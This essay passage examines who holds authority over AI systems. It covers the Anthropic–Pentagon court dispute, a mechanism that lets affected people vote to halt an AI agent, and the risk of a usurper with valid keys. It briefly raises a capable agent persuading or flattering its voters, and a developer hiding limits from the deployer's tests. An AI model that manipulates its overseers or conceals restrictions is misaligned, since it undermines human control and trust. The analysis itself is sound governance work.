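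In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which deployed the model and wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

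The statute covers technology whose function somebody might manipulate. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, noted that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical system would fail when needed. The majority did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why, according to the Associated Press story in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

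Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that she read the statute as not covering a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces. In her view, Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, and the ruling lets the department tell a contractor to accept its terms or become a national security threat.

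The parties also disagreed about how much control a developer keeps. The department at first claimed that Anthropic held an "operational veto" over Claude after installation on classified systems. Anthropic called that demonstrably false and said the government had dropped it. According to Anthropic, the government then fell back on arguing that the company might secretly build in limits before delivery that the department's tests would miss. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes the filing.

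The fallback argument has some force, because no buyer can test everything a model might refuse to do. But it applies to every developer, including those that publish no restrictions, and a buyer can plan around a restriction it knows about. The government's supporters have a better argument about predictability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that an earlier decision in Anthropic's favour gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Even a published restriction can be unclear in some cases, as the argument over the overseas operation showed.

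In that earlier decision, in August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, ABC News reported. The appeals court saw no conflict between the rulings, because the statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" while the one before it covers "any person", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three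 major cases since 2018.

Neither court decided who holds authority over what a model does. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, welcomed the September ruling as keeping private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. But a developer's restriction limits what the deployer can do with the system without ordering anything, much as a supplier limits a buyer's options by declining to sell something. Unlike the buyer, who knows at once, the deployer may discover the restriction only when someone needs the forbidden action.

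The welfare department faces a smaller version of this problem. If a model update made its software less likely to suspend families with babies, the developer would have changed public policy without public authority. An update that made suspensions more likely would be worse, because claimants would lose money under a standard no official had adopted. The department can limit both risks by naming the model version in the grant, so a new version has no authority until the head approves it.

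### Letting affected people fund a halt

The claimant has had no say in any of these arrangements beyond her vote and her right to appeal. Chandra and colleagues propose giving affected people direct control over whether an AI agent keeps running. Their mechanism works in rounds:

1. Each verified person receives an allowance of a special currency, and may spend some of it to authorise the agent or to halt it.
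2. The mechanism adds up each side's support as S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where each c is one person's contribution.
3. The agent may run if support for it reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent is higher than the margin for letting it continue.
4. If it passes, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the agent stops.

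An outside safety limit overrides any vote. The company that deploys the agent also posts a bond, which goes to people who objected and suffered independently verified harm. In return, the company's liability is capped at the bond as long as it keeps to the licence.

The square roots favour many small contributors over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute less in total, 20 units against 36, but they win by (5 × 2)² = 100 to 6² = 36.

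This is attractive for a shared resource such as a city's power grid, where most people have a stake in both outcomes. Benefit enforcement is different because the harm falls on a few. Suppose 100 taxpayers each contribute 1 unit to keep the compliance system running, and 20 suspended claimants each contribute 4 to halt it. The taxpayers win by 10,000 to 1,600, and the claimants would have to contribute 25 units each to tie. A broad majority that contributes a little can outvote a small minority that is losing its rent money. Appeals and courts exist partly to protect people in that position.

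The opposite danger is that tax evaders would pay to halt a tax office's enforcement system. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to mean a pause and a review, which would limit the damage.

The paper rates public benefits systems a "medium" fit, partly because computing determines only some of their impact. Comparing declarations with payroll records takes little computing, so a tight computing budget might not prevent many suspensions. The paper does not settle who counts as affected. Its central unsolved problem is that a capable agent could persuade or flatter the people who vote on it. The work is theoretical, and nobody has yet run the mechanism on a real agent. A legislature would also have to adopt the mechanism, since a vote of contributors cannot take away a power that a statute gives to the head.

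### A usurper with valid keys

People who call for human authority over machines may mean that every action must trace back to an identifiable human, or that this human must hold the power legitimately. Suppose a faction seizes the welfare ministry. Its publicly known leader takes over the office's signing key and orders the compliance system to suspend payments to the faction's opponents. The system's grant is amended to allow this, and the decision point accepts each order.

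| Case | Traceable to a known person? | Does that person hold the power legitimately? | Do the software's checks pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawful head signs the grant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The usurper signs with the office's key | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unidentified thief signs with a copied key | No | No | Yes |
| The lawful head orders a suspension by telephone and nobody records it | No | Yes | No |

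The software treats the first three cases alike. The usurper could publish an accurate audit trail, and outsiders who recomputed it would confirm that the suspensions followed the new rule.

*Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) calls this second kind of failure "obedient tyranny", in which the machine does exactly what an illegitimate ruler wants. Nguyen requires that an identifiable human authority limits the machine and can stop it, and that the people governed can see how that authority uses its power and take that power back. Legality isn't enough, Nguyen argues, because sophisticated autocracies carefully follow their own laws.

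Philosophers disagree about what else legitimacy takes. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reviews several accounts:

- David Estlund argues that expertise does not make anyone the boss. A usurper who runs benefits more accurately than the lawful head has no more right to run them.
- Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A competent and fair usurper might partly pass this test.
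- Philip Pettit objects to anyone's having uncontrolled power to interfere with others, even if they never use it. The usurper fails, however kind.

A lawfully appointed head would also fail Pettit's test if claimants could not contest the head's decisions, so tracing authority to a lawful office is not enough to show that it is legitimate either.

A court has dealt with a case close to that of the usurper. In 1965 Rhodesia's white-minority government unilaterally declared independence from Britain, which was unlawful under British law. Daniel Madzimbamuto was then in detention under emergency powers. When the lawful emergency ran out, the regime renewed it and kept him locked up under an order in the usual form. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council in London held that the order had no legal validity, although everybody knew who was responsible for the detention. Rhodesia's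 judges declined to follow the ruling.

Automation makes a usurper's work easier, because a faction that wants to stop 500 payments a day would otherwise need clerks, some of whom might refuse or leak the list. Nguyen also notes that a tyrant would want the same tools that keep machines under control: complete logs, identity checks on every action and a switch that halts everything. Nguyen proposes keeping those tools under independent review and outside any single authority's control. A developer's refusal to support mass surveillance can also obstruct a usurper, though voters did not choose the developer and cannot remove it.

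The department can add another obstacle by making the root grant expire every year unless an outside body, such as a committee of the legislature, signs the renewal with its own key. A usurper would then lose the system's authority at the next renewal date without anyone having to revoke it. This works only while the usurper does not change the software. Someone who controls the building can order the engineers to install a new root key, and then the engineers, the banks and the courts each have to decide whether to go along with it.
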